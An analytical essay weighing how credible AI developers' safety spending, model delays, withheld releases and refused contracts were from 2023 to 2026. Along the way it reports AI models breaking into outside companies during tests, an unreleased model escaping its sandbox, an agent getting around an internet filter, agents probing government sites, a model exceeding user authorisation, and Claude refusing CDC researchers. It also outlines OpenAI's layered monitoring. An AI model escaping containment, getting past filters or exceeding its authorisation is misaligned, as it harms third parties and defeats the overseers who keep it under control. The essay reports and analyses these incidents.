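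Critics infer from such closures that the companies cared less about safety than before. Companies usually reply that the work continues in other teams. This reply has some merit, because product engineers can ignore a separate safety team, and researchers who sit beside the people training a model may find problems sooner. OpenAI had also said from the beginning that many teams would contribute to superintelligence alignment.

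A company would say this whether it had spread the work or lost interest in it. Suppose that every company that had spread the work would say so, and that 90% of companies that had lost interest would say the same. An outsider who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the work continues should then raise that to about 53%.

The refusals of computing power are better evidence. They began before the team closed, so spreading its work across the company after May 2024 cannot explain them. Other teams may already have been doing the work and using the computing power this team was refused. But OpenAI could have published a figure for that use, and its failure to do so when Kahn asked counts modestly against this explanation.

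A general shortage of chips is another possible explanation. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that executives often refused researchers who did not work on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, or gave them too little to test their ideas. The teams behind its image and video models also felt neglected. Altman had declared a "code red" in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power.

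If the same thing happened in 2023 and 2024, Superalignment's leaders may have lost an ordinary competition for chips, without anyone deciding that safety no longer mattered. That would reflect better on OpenAI's motives, but it would not make the company's pledge more credible, because reserving computing power for a team is meant to exempt it from that competition.

The best way to tell a reorganisation from a change of priorities would be to compare the total staff time and computing power that the company spent on the problem, across all teams, in the year before the closure and the year after it. If the totals held steady, the company's account would be right. Without those figures, outsiders could look at what the team's former members were doing a year later. The closure would have been a reorganisation if 20 of the 25 were still working on how to control systems smarter than people,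 and a change of priorities if 20 were improving ChatGPT.

It would also help to know who was responsible for the original goal after the team closed. When several teams share work, it can continue for years without anyone noticing that the hardest part has stopped. Publications are easier to count, but they lag the research by months, and companies have commercial reasons to keep some results secret.

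Both accounts can be partly true. Altman and Brockman's reply suggests that OpenAI wanted more testing of current models and less theory about distant ones. Other teams could have taken up the testing while the problem OpenAI had created Superalignment to solve received less attention. Leike and Sutskever's supporters will think OpenAI abandoned the only work that mattered, but people who think we learn most about future models by studying current ones will see little loss.

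### The reallocations of 2026

Developers moved people and chips to safety work in 2026, after several incidents in which AI models attacked real computer systems during tests. The reported figures measure different things.

Anthropic's first figure, from its own August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, is that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Not all of that is a sacrifice for safety in the sense used in its safety framework. Customers pay for reliable service and data protection, and a growing company would probably have moved some of those engineers anyway. Anthropic gave up the product work they would have done, but it recovers part of that loss through better products.

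The second figure comes from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), in which he also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. According to Mathur's summary of the essay in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train its models and run them for users. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

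This second move probably cost Anthropic more per person. Those who train frontier models are scarce, and their usual work determines how good the next model will be. On the other hand, Anthropic had just postponed the training of that model by about six weeks, so some of them may have had less to do. Lending out a team during a delay is cheaper than lending it out in the middle of a training run. (The delay may equally have been the price of moving them, in which case counting both would count the same cost twice.)

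How long the staff stay in safety work matters more than how many moved. A hundred people would do about 12 person-years of work in six weeks and 200 in two years. Even if each cost $1 million a year, their pay for six weeks would be about $12 million. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's market value at around $1.3 trillion shortly after its shares began trading. Pay understates the value of the capability work forgone, but losing six weeks of that work would still be a small sacrifice for a company of that size. If most of the hundred are still working on safety at the end of 2027, the move will deserve much more credit.

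Some safety work cannot be undone. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and those fixes will remain if its priorities change. It also built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft. An irreversible measure can still have a low net cost, however. The clusters protect Anthropic's own property as well as the public, so a company that cared only about its secrets might have built them too.

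According to Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a test environment meant to isolate it from other systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents the changes as stronger monitoring, alignment research and security. Reports put the shift at 5 to 10% of OpenAI's computing power. That figure is less firmly established than Anthropic's staff numbers, which at least come from the company itself.

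Five or 10% of OpenAI's current computing power could easily be more than 20% of what it had in July 2023. For 5% to be more, the company's computing power must have more than quadrupled since then; for 10%, it must have more than doubled. But the share already devoted to safety before any shift is unknown. A developer that moved 5% to safety on top of an existing 10% would have a very different programme from one that started with nothing.

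A third percentage, also 20%, could be confused with the pledge to Superalignment, but it has a different base. Constantin (2026) reported it in August in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that it applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. Inference is the computing a model does to produce output, as opposed to the computing used to train it. If monitored inference used a quarter of a company's computing power, monitoring would add 5% to the company's total.

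OpenAI monitors its models in stages. Detectors that use little computing power scan a model's internal activity as it writes and flag anything suspicious to AI agents, which investigate it with increasing thoroughness. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this during tests with tools and during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also requires monitoring whenever its more powerful Astra model runs.

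This commitment has two advantages over the Superalignment pledge. Its cost rises with use, so OpenAI pays more for monitoring as it runs its strongest models more, whereas a fixed quantity of chips matters less as the company grows. And while the rule remains in force, executives cannot deprive the monitoring of computing power by quietly refusing one request after another. They would have to change the rule or ignore it, and the engineers would know. But OpenAI made the rule and can repeal it. OpenAI also has its own strong interest in stopping its models from breaking into other companies, so a careless developer that had suffered the same embarrassment might well have bought the same monitoring.

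### Making the spending harder to take back

A developer could make its safety budget more credible to outsiders by giving up control of part of it. The simplest way is to endow an independent foundation with enough money to pay for years of research. Like any sunk cost, an endowment doesn't hold the developer to its other promises, but it does keep the research going if the developer loses interest, which OpenAI's pledge did not do.

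A foundation can hire people and rent chips, but safety research also needs the developer's unreleased models, which only the developer can supply. A fixed sum also shrinks relative to a fast-growing company, just as the 20 units did. The developer could give shares instead, which would rise in value as the company grew, but the foundation would then profit from the rapid progress whose dangers it was studying.

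A contract with an outside body, such as a university or a government institute, could cover access and computing power as well. The developer might owe the institute a set number of chip-hours each quarter and pay damages if it failed to deliver. The damages would have to be high enough to deter the developer from keeping the chips during a shortage. Suppose the chips are worth 20 a year when the parties sign and 40 during a shortage. If the damages were 30, the developer would keep the chips and pay, just when reserved capacity is most valuable. The institute must also be willing to sue a company on which its research depends. If the developer instead bought the chip-hours from a cloud provider in the institute's name, it could no longer withhold the computing power, but it could still withhold access to its models.

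A published minimum would be easier to set up. The developer would promise to use at least a set share of its computing power, such as 5%, for safety research every quarter and to publish the actual figure. Because the minimum is a percentage of current capacity, it would grow as the company added computing power. If OpenAI had published quarterly figures for Superalignment, outsiders would have learned about the shortfall within months, while Sutskever and Leike were still there to object. Instead, outsiders learned about it from anonymous sources after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

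A developer can get around a floor by relabeling its work. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes the chatbot easier to sell, and a company that is short of its 5% will be tempted to count all of it. The floor therefore needs a definition of safety research that the developer can't revise on its own, and outsiders must be able to check the figures. A listed company like Anthropic may have an extra reason to be accurate, because investors can sue over misleading statements about spending.

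A floor with a penalty would be stronger than either a floor or an endowment alone. A developer could agree to pay an independent foundation twice the market value of any shortfall in computing power, and the foundation would spend the money on the safety work. Diverting chips worth 3 units to a product would then cost the developer 6 units, so it would divert them only if they were worth more than double their market price to it.

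Research plans can go wrong, and OpenAI may have been right to prefer testing real models to theorising about hypothetical ones. An agreement that guaranteed four years of computing power to one team and one method could therefore waste most of it. The developer can avoid much of that waste by fixing the amount of computing power and leaving the choice of research open, as OpenAI did when it said that its priorities would evolve. That choice should then belong at least partly to someone who isn't also responsible for releasing a product.

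## Delayed and withheld models

Holding back a model is harder to undo than most safety spending, because a developer can return safety staff and chips to product work within days but can't recover the weeks when it could have been selling the model. The cost depends on what the developer holds back and what it keeps doing in the meantime, and "pause" in news reports can mean several quite different things.

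### Four ways to hold back

A developer can delay training a model, delay releasing a finished one, offer it only to chosen customers, or limit how its own staff use it. Limits on internal use have become important because developers now use their best models to help build the next ones. In autumn 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

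| What the developer does | Sales | Lead over rivals | Help with the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays a training run | Lost months later, when the model would have gone on sale | Shrinks if rivals keep training | Comes later |
| Delays a release | Lost at once | Shrinks in the market but not in research | Unaffected |
| Limits who gets the model | Lost from the customers it turns away | Shrinks a little in the market | Unaffected |
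| Limits its own use of the model | Unaffected at first | Shrinks if the model would have sped up research | Lost while the limit lasts |

A developer that delays a release sacrifices less than it appears to if its staff can use the model in the meantime. If it kept every new model to itself for six months, it would lose a lot of money but might not fall behind in research. The delay also protects the public less than it seems to, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as several did in 2026.

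The cost of turning customers away depends on who they are. Suppose a model would earn 10 a week on open sale, 6 of it from fifty large companies. A developer that sells only to those fifty gives up 4 a week, or less if it uses the spare chips to serve customers of its other models.

A training delay loses the developer no sales at first, because the model would not have been on sale for months anyway. But it postpones everything that would have followed, including the use of the model to build its successor. A delay is also hard to detect from outside, because only insiders know when a training run should have started, whereas anyone can check whether a model is on sale.

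### Before 2026

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. It published a small version and withheld the largest, saying that people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. OpenAI lost no sales from the delay because it had no product to sell. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity, and critics have made the same accusation about later restricted releases.

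In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of Claude but did not release it, partly to test it further and partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023, the same month Anthropic released Claude.

CSET's brief on costly signals compared OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a long report on the model's risks, with Anthropic's decision to delay Claude. It treated the system card as a signal that OpenAI cared about building safe systems, and the delay as a signal of restraint. It judged OpenAI's signal less successful because the company had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while it was still testing GPT-4, and other companies had hurried to catch up.

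The comparison caused trouble at OpenAI because Helen Toner, one of the brief's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to her about the brief. He thought it criticised OpenAI and praised a competitor while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the brief as academic work. The board dismissed Altman within weeks of its publication, though board members had other disagreements with him.

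The brief rightly covers what each company did while it waited. OpenAI had a weaker chatbot on the market, and Anthropic had no product. But it is easy to overstate what Anthropic knowingly gave up. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so in mid-2022 Anthropic can hardly have expected a chatbot to be worth as much as it turned out to be. Outsiders should judge Anthropic's motives by what it expected Claude to earn, even if Claude would really have earned far more.

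Models also run late for ordinary reasons. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but that autumn Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. He gave no safety reason, and OpenAI and Google reportedly had similar delays. In early 2025, a few days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety team raised an alarm because it feared the model could give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Amodei told staff to take the time they needed to assess the risk. The model turned out to be less dangerous than the team had feared.

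A delay is better evidence of care when the developer names a specific danger before it knows whether the model poses it, as Anthropic did internally with Claude 3.7. If the developer gives no reason for a delay, outsiders should assume it was not a safety measure.

### Models for selected customers

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but gave a limited group access to it as Claude Mythos Preview. The company did so because of the model's skill at finding security holes, rather than anything the model had done. Such a restriction gives the owners of vulnerable software time to fix it before attackers have the same tool.

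Anthropic kept selling its other models, and its business did not visibly suffer. The Indian Express reports that its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The restriction on this line of models was also temporary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, among the company's publicly available models. Anthropic therefore gave up some months of wider sales of one product, while its sales were growing about as fast as it could supply computing power for them.

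Anthropic also benefited from withholding Mythos Preview, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors how capable the model is. Amodei later wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance, claims that may be true but are also very good advertising.

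Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and restricted access to it at first, as 9to5Google reported. Twelve days earlier, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google had disclosed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. The disclosure may have influenced the launch, but the restriction alone is very weak evidence of Google's care, since companies often give new software to a few customers first, to find faults or because they can't yet serve everyone. The restriction would be informative if Google had tied wider access to a safety condition, such as a test the model must pass.

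### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic made a similar admission about three organisations on 30 July, and that Meta made one on 5 August. Most of these break-ins happened during security tests that should have kept the models away from real systems.

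Anthropic responded by suspending some of its pre-release cybersecurity tests and pausing the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions, and thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

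OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers. The pause may have delayed that launch, but it can't have delayed it by much, since only sixteen days separated the two announcements.

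OpenAI's second pause, in late September, was broader, covering training, testing and the use of tools by the company's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The company was reacting to something that had already gone wrong, though news agencies differed on what. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

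On 28 September, news outlets reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU, the company's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

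Shelving a finished model is a real sacrifice, because the developer has already paid to train it. But OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so withholding its successor sacrificed only the extra revenue that a somewhat better model would have brought. A model that exceeds its instructions is also hard to sell to customers such as banks.

The incidents also weaken these pauses as evidence of OpenAI's motives. A company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers has reason to pause whatever it thinks about safety. Suppose 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would pause after such an incident. An outsider who thought a developer was 50% likely to be careful should then raise that estimate only to about 54%. If half of careful developers and 15% of careless ones would pause without an incident, seeing a developer do so should raise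 the estimate from 50% to about 77%. These percentages are guesses, but they show why it matters that Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's next delay.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was acting "proactively" and that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted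 the decision.

The claim is accurate if it means that no particular breach triggered the delay. The decision was more voluntary than OpenAI's, but Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems that same year, and the company had spent months under pressure to respond.

Much of the company's work continued during the delay. Customers could still buy every existing model. According to Rojas, a footnote in the essay says that smaller-scale research also continued and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Anthropic used the time partly to move staff to safety work. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. However, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

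The essay also disclosed that Anthropic had restricted internal use of one finished frontier model pending further testing. The company had also held back general releases, though reports differ on the extent. Scripps News describes a current pause on releasing new frontier models, while Rojas describes one that was to last until the company's tools for detecting misuse had improved. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause applied only to some models, which would fit with the release of Mythos 5.2 and another model, Fable 5.2, three weeks before the essay.

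Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training a more capable model. During that time it will not use the model for capability research, though safety work can begin once the company approves the model for internal use. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. It limits work that Anthropic values highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI.

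A two-week delay sacrifices very little work, however. If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one, withholding it from them for 14 days means losing 2.8 days of work at the old pace. The loss is less than a day if testing would have kept the model out of use for the first ten days anyway. Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would mean losing 12 to 18 days of work. Anthropic has therefore adopted at most about a quarter of the delay he thinks every company should have to observe. A careful developer might reasonably refuse to wait that long alone, but a careless one could easily copy the two-week delay.

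### One delay or two?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, disclosed a training delay. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company said it had put off pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property.

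This may be the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. Both delays concerned pretraining of a new frontier model and were meant to protect its weights, and their stated lengths, six weeks and more than a month, are consistent. If they are the same delay, Anthropic had already decided by late October to move the start from November to January, and the prospectus reported the decision.

The dates are hard to reconcile, though, because the prospectus described a delay in the past tense when a run planned for November could not yet have been late. Perhaps Anthropic first meant to start in September or early October, moved the start to November to improve its security, and then moved it again to January. In that case the total delay is at least ten weeks. The prospectus may instead have been referring to a different model, whose pretraining has since begun. It mentioned only theft, while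 Amodei also gave alignment as a reason.

Amodei's paragraph announcing the delay doesn't mention the earlier disclosure. The close match in purpose and length makes one delay somewhat more likely than two, but the evidence is inconclusive. Until Anthropic gives the original start date, outsiders should count one delay of six weeks, because adding the two figures could credit the company with nearly twice the time it gave up.

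If there was only one delay, investors had known about it since October, when Anthropic told them about it in a list of risks. The company warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

### What the delay might cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, said that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its closest competitor, although it lost some to any company that did not slow down.

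The lost revenue is easier to estimate. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. Added to the $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, that makes $33.1 billion, close to the nine-month total of $33.2 billion that EconoTimes reported from the final prospectus. Third-quarter revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week, or $7.8 billion over six weeks. A six-week delay would defer about $0.4 billion if the new model would have raised revenue by 5%, or about $2.3 billion if it would have raised revenue by 30%.

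The range of 5 to 30% is a guess. New models clearly matter to sales, since the prospectus itself says that releasing more capable ones is essential to attracting customers, but nobody outside the company can say how much a particular model would add. The estimate also makes three simplifying assumptions:

- Revenue stays at its third-quarter level. It had in fact grown by 45% in three months. If it kept growing at that rate and the model came out three quarters later, the same delay would defer between $1.2 billion and $7.1 billion.
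- A start six weeks late means a release six weeks late. If smaller-scale research lets Anthropic recover two of the six weeks, the original range falls to between $0.3 billion and $1.6 billion.
- Revenue is a fair measure of loss. Anthropic spent 55% of its first-half revenue on computing and infrastructure. If the deferred sales would have needed computing power in the same proportion, the company forgoes only about $0.2 billion to $1 billion after paying for it.

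However, computing costs may not fall when sales do. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, and must pay most of that whether or not it uses the capacity. With the chips already paid for, almost all of the deferred revenue would have been profit.

Deferred revenue isn't always lost. If all later models also arrive six weeks late, Anthropic eventually collects most of the money. If the next model keeps its original release date, the delayed one has six weeks less on the market, and Anthropic loses those sales.

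The estimate leaves out customers who switch to a rival and stay there. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so many of them can switch quickly. Losing 2% of its revenue for a year would cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion at the third-quarter rate, as much as the middle of the estimate. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic gains from better security. If the theft of its weights would cost it $50 billion, and six weeks of work reduced the chance of theft by two percentage points, the work would be worth $1 billion to shareholders alone.

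The six-week delay had a real cost, but Anthropic could bear it easily. Even $2.3 billion is less than 0.2% of the company's value of around $1.3 trillion, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion from its share sale.

### Other reasons to wait

A company short of chips might have started in January anyway. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the prospectus on a contract for computing power from SpaceXAI, under which Anthropic expected to receive the full capacity in December 2026. That would make a large training run easier to begin in January. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a model and would naturally spend the next few weeks on the later stages of its training.

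A chip shortage is the most plausible rival explanation for Anthropic's delay, though the only evidence for it is timing. Anthropic buys capacity from several other suppliers, and it may have wanted SpaceXAI's chips to serve customers. Moving a training run onto new, more secure machines could also take six weeks, in which case it would be hard to tell whether the shortage or the safety measure caused the delay. If a shortage would also have delayed 40% of careless developers, the earlier estimate of 77% falls to about 56%.

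Another commenter replied that if the delay were a cover for business as usual, an insider would probably expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against a true but partial explanation, such as when managers have two reasons to accept a delay and announce only one.

The possibility that a model was held back because it was a weak product fits the OpenAI cases better than the Anthropic one. A model that ignores the limits its users set needs more work before it can be sold, so commercial caution alone might have been enough reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz describes a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and considers its growth of 45% in a quarter disappointing by the company's own standards. A developer in that position would usually want to release its next model sooner. If Anthropic believed the new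 model would restore its lead, it gave up more than the estimated revenue by delaying the release.

OpenAI also had the greatest legal exposure, since its agents had attacked an outside company and probed government sites. Further incidents could have brought lawsuits or new rules, so even a developer unconcerned about safety would have paused if it had good legal advice. In October the FTC formally demanded information from Anthropic about consumer protection, privacy, and the safety and security of its products. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the resulting scrutiny might force changes in how it develops and releases models. That could help explain why it held back releases, but it explains a pretraining delay less well, because consumers can't be harmed by a model that hasn't been trained, though better security might satisfy the FTC.

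It is hard to rule out publicity as a motive when a company announces its own restraint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's call in June for an industry-wide slowdown came days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. The November essay came eleven days after the shares began trading, too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold them. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. A single day's price shows little about cause, particularly after a sharp fall in AI shares, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

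The prospectus doesn't fit the publicity explanation very well. Mowshowitz thought it played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. A company that wanted credit for its sacrifices would be unlikely to present the delay as a risk to revenue. The essay had another audience, though. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measures demonstrated its belief in the principles he wanted Congress to put into law, and his case is stronger if the company already follows some of them. Anthropic would benefit from such a law if it slowed less prepared rivals, but unlike the delay, the law would also bind Anthropic.

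In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz is unconvinced by Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. He thinks that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term cost to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The six-week delay looks like a case of accepting a short-term cost to do the right thing, unless late chips forced it.

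In January, once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, it will be easier to test whether a shortage of chips explains the delay. Anthropic will then owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month. If the security work is still unfinished and Anthropic extends the delay, it will be holding back its next model even though it has the chips.

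## Customers and contracts refused

A developer that delays a model can still sell it later, but one that turns a customer away may lose that customer permanently. A powerful customer may also try to punish the developer for refusing. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models without restrictions, and the government responded by trying to bar the company from all federal business.

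### What a refusal costs

Developers' usage policies prohibit certain uses of their models. If a buyer reads the policy and goes elsewhere, outsiders never learn of the lost sale. They are more likely to hear about a contract that falls through or a customer that loses access. Losses from retaliation are usually the easiest to see, and they can far exceed the value of the original sale.

A developer that refuses a contract gives up less than the contract's price. Suppose a customer would pay $10 million a year for a service that costs $4 million to provide. Refusing costs the developer $6 million a year. But if chips are scarce and another customer would pay $9 million for the same computing power, refusing costs only $1 million. Anthropic was close to that position in 2026, when it was short of computing power for its growing sales.

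A developer loses no revenue by banning uses that nobody has offered to pay for. If it has no military customers, it can forbid the use of its models to guide missiles, and even a careless developer might do so for the publicity. Keeping the ban costs it revenue only when a buyer wants a forbidden use. Outsiders then know who the buyer is and roughly how much it would have paid, and they can see whether the developer keeps the ban.

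### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Much of what is publicly known about their later dispute with Anthropic comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always forbidden using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance with those terms in place, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

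The terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. Anthropic could not technically enforce the two remaining bans or see how the department was using the model, so it was relying on the department to keep its word.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

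On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect without the old pause pledge, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's affiliates or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

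Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The buyer and the contract in this refusal are both known. The department wanted the right to use Claude for anything lawful, so the money was tied to that contract term rather than to a particular forbidden project. The department is not known to have ordered an autonomous weapon or a surveillance system from Anthropic.

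### The government's case

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made this argument to the appeals court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology, or set conditions on its use, may endanger an operation even if it does not intend sabotage.

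The department could point to some incidents. Claude had refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. He also testified that Anthropic had said the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either ban.

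Anthropic had answers to most of this. The disease researchers had been using its ordinary commercial model, and the company had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that he did not object to how it used Claude in the operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

But the department would eventually want newer models, and Anthropic would train them. The appeals court gave weight to this, writing that the department could not rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the department feared loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

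These are good reasons for a military to buy its AI from someone else, but much weaker reasons to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement would have done. The government's conduct also makes it harder to believe that it thought Anthropic was dangerous. Days before designating the company a risk, Hegseth had threatened to force it to keep supplying the military. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

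### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that the law in her case covered adversaries who might sabotage a system, which did not describe Anthropic. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

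The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was hearing the case under a different law, passed in 2018, and on 8 April it refused to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

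The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

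The two courts also disagreed about why Anthropic was being punished. The appeals court thought it was for refusing a contract term, while Lin thought it was for the public criticism. She read one of the department's filings as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures just by accepting the terms on 27 February. If she is right, a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. In that case, most of the later damage came from speaking out, not from keeping the two bans.

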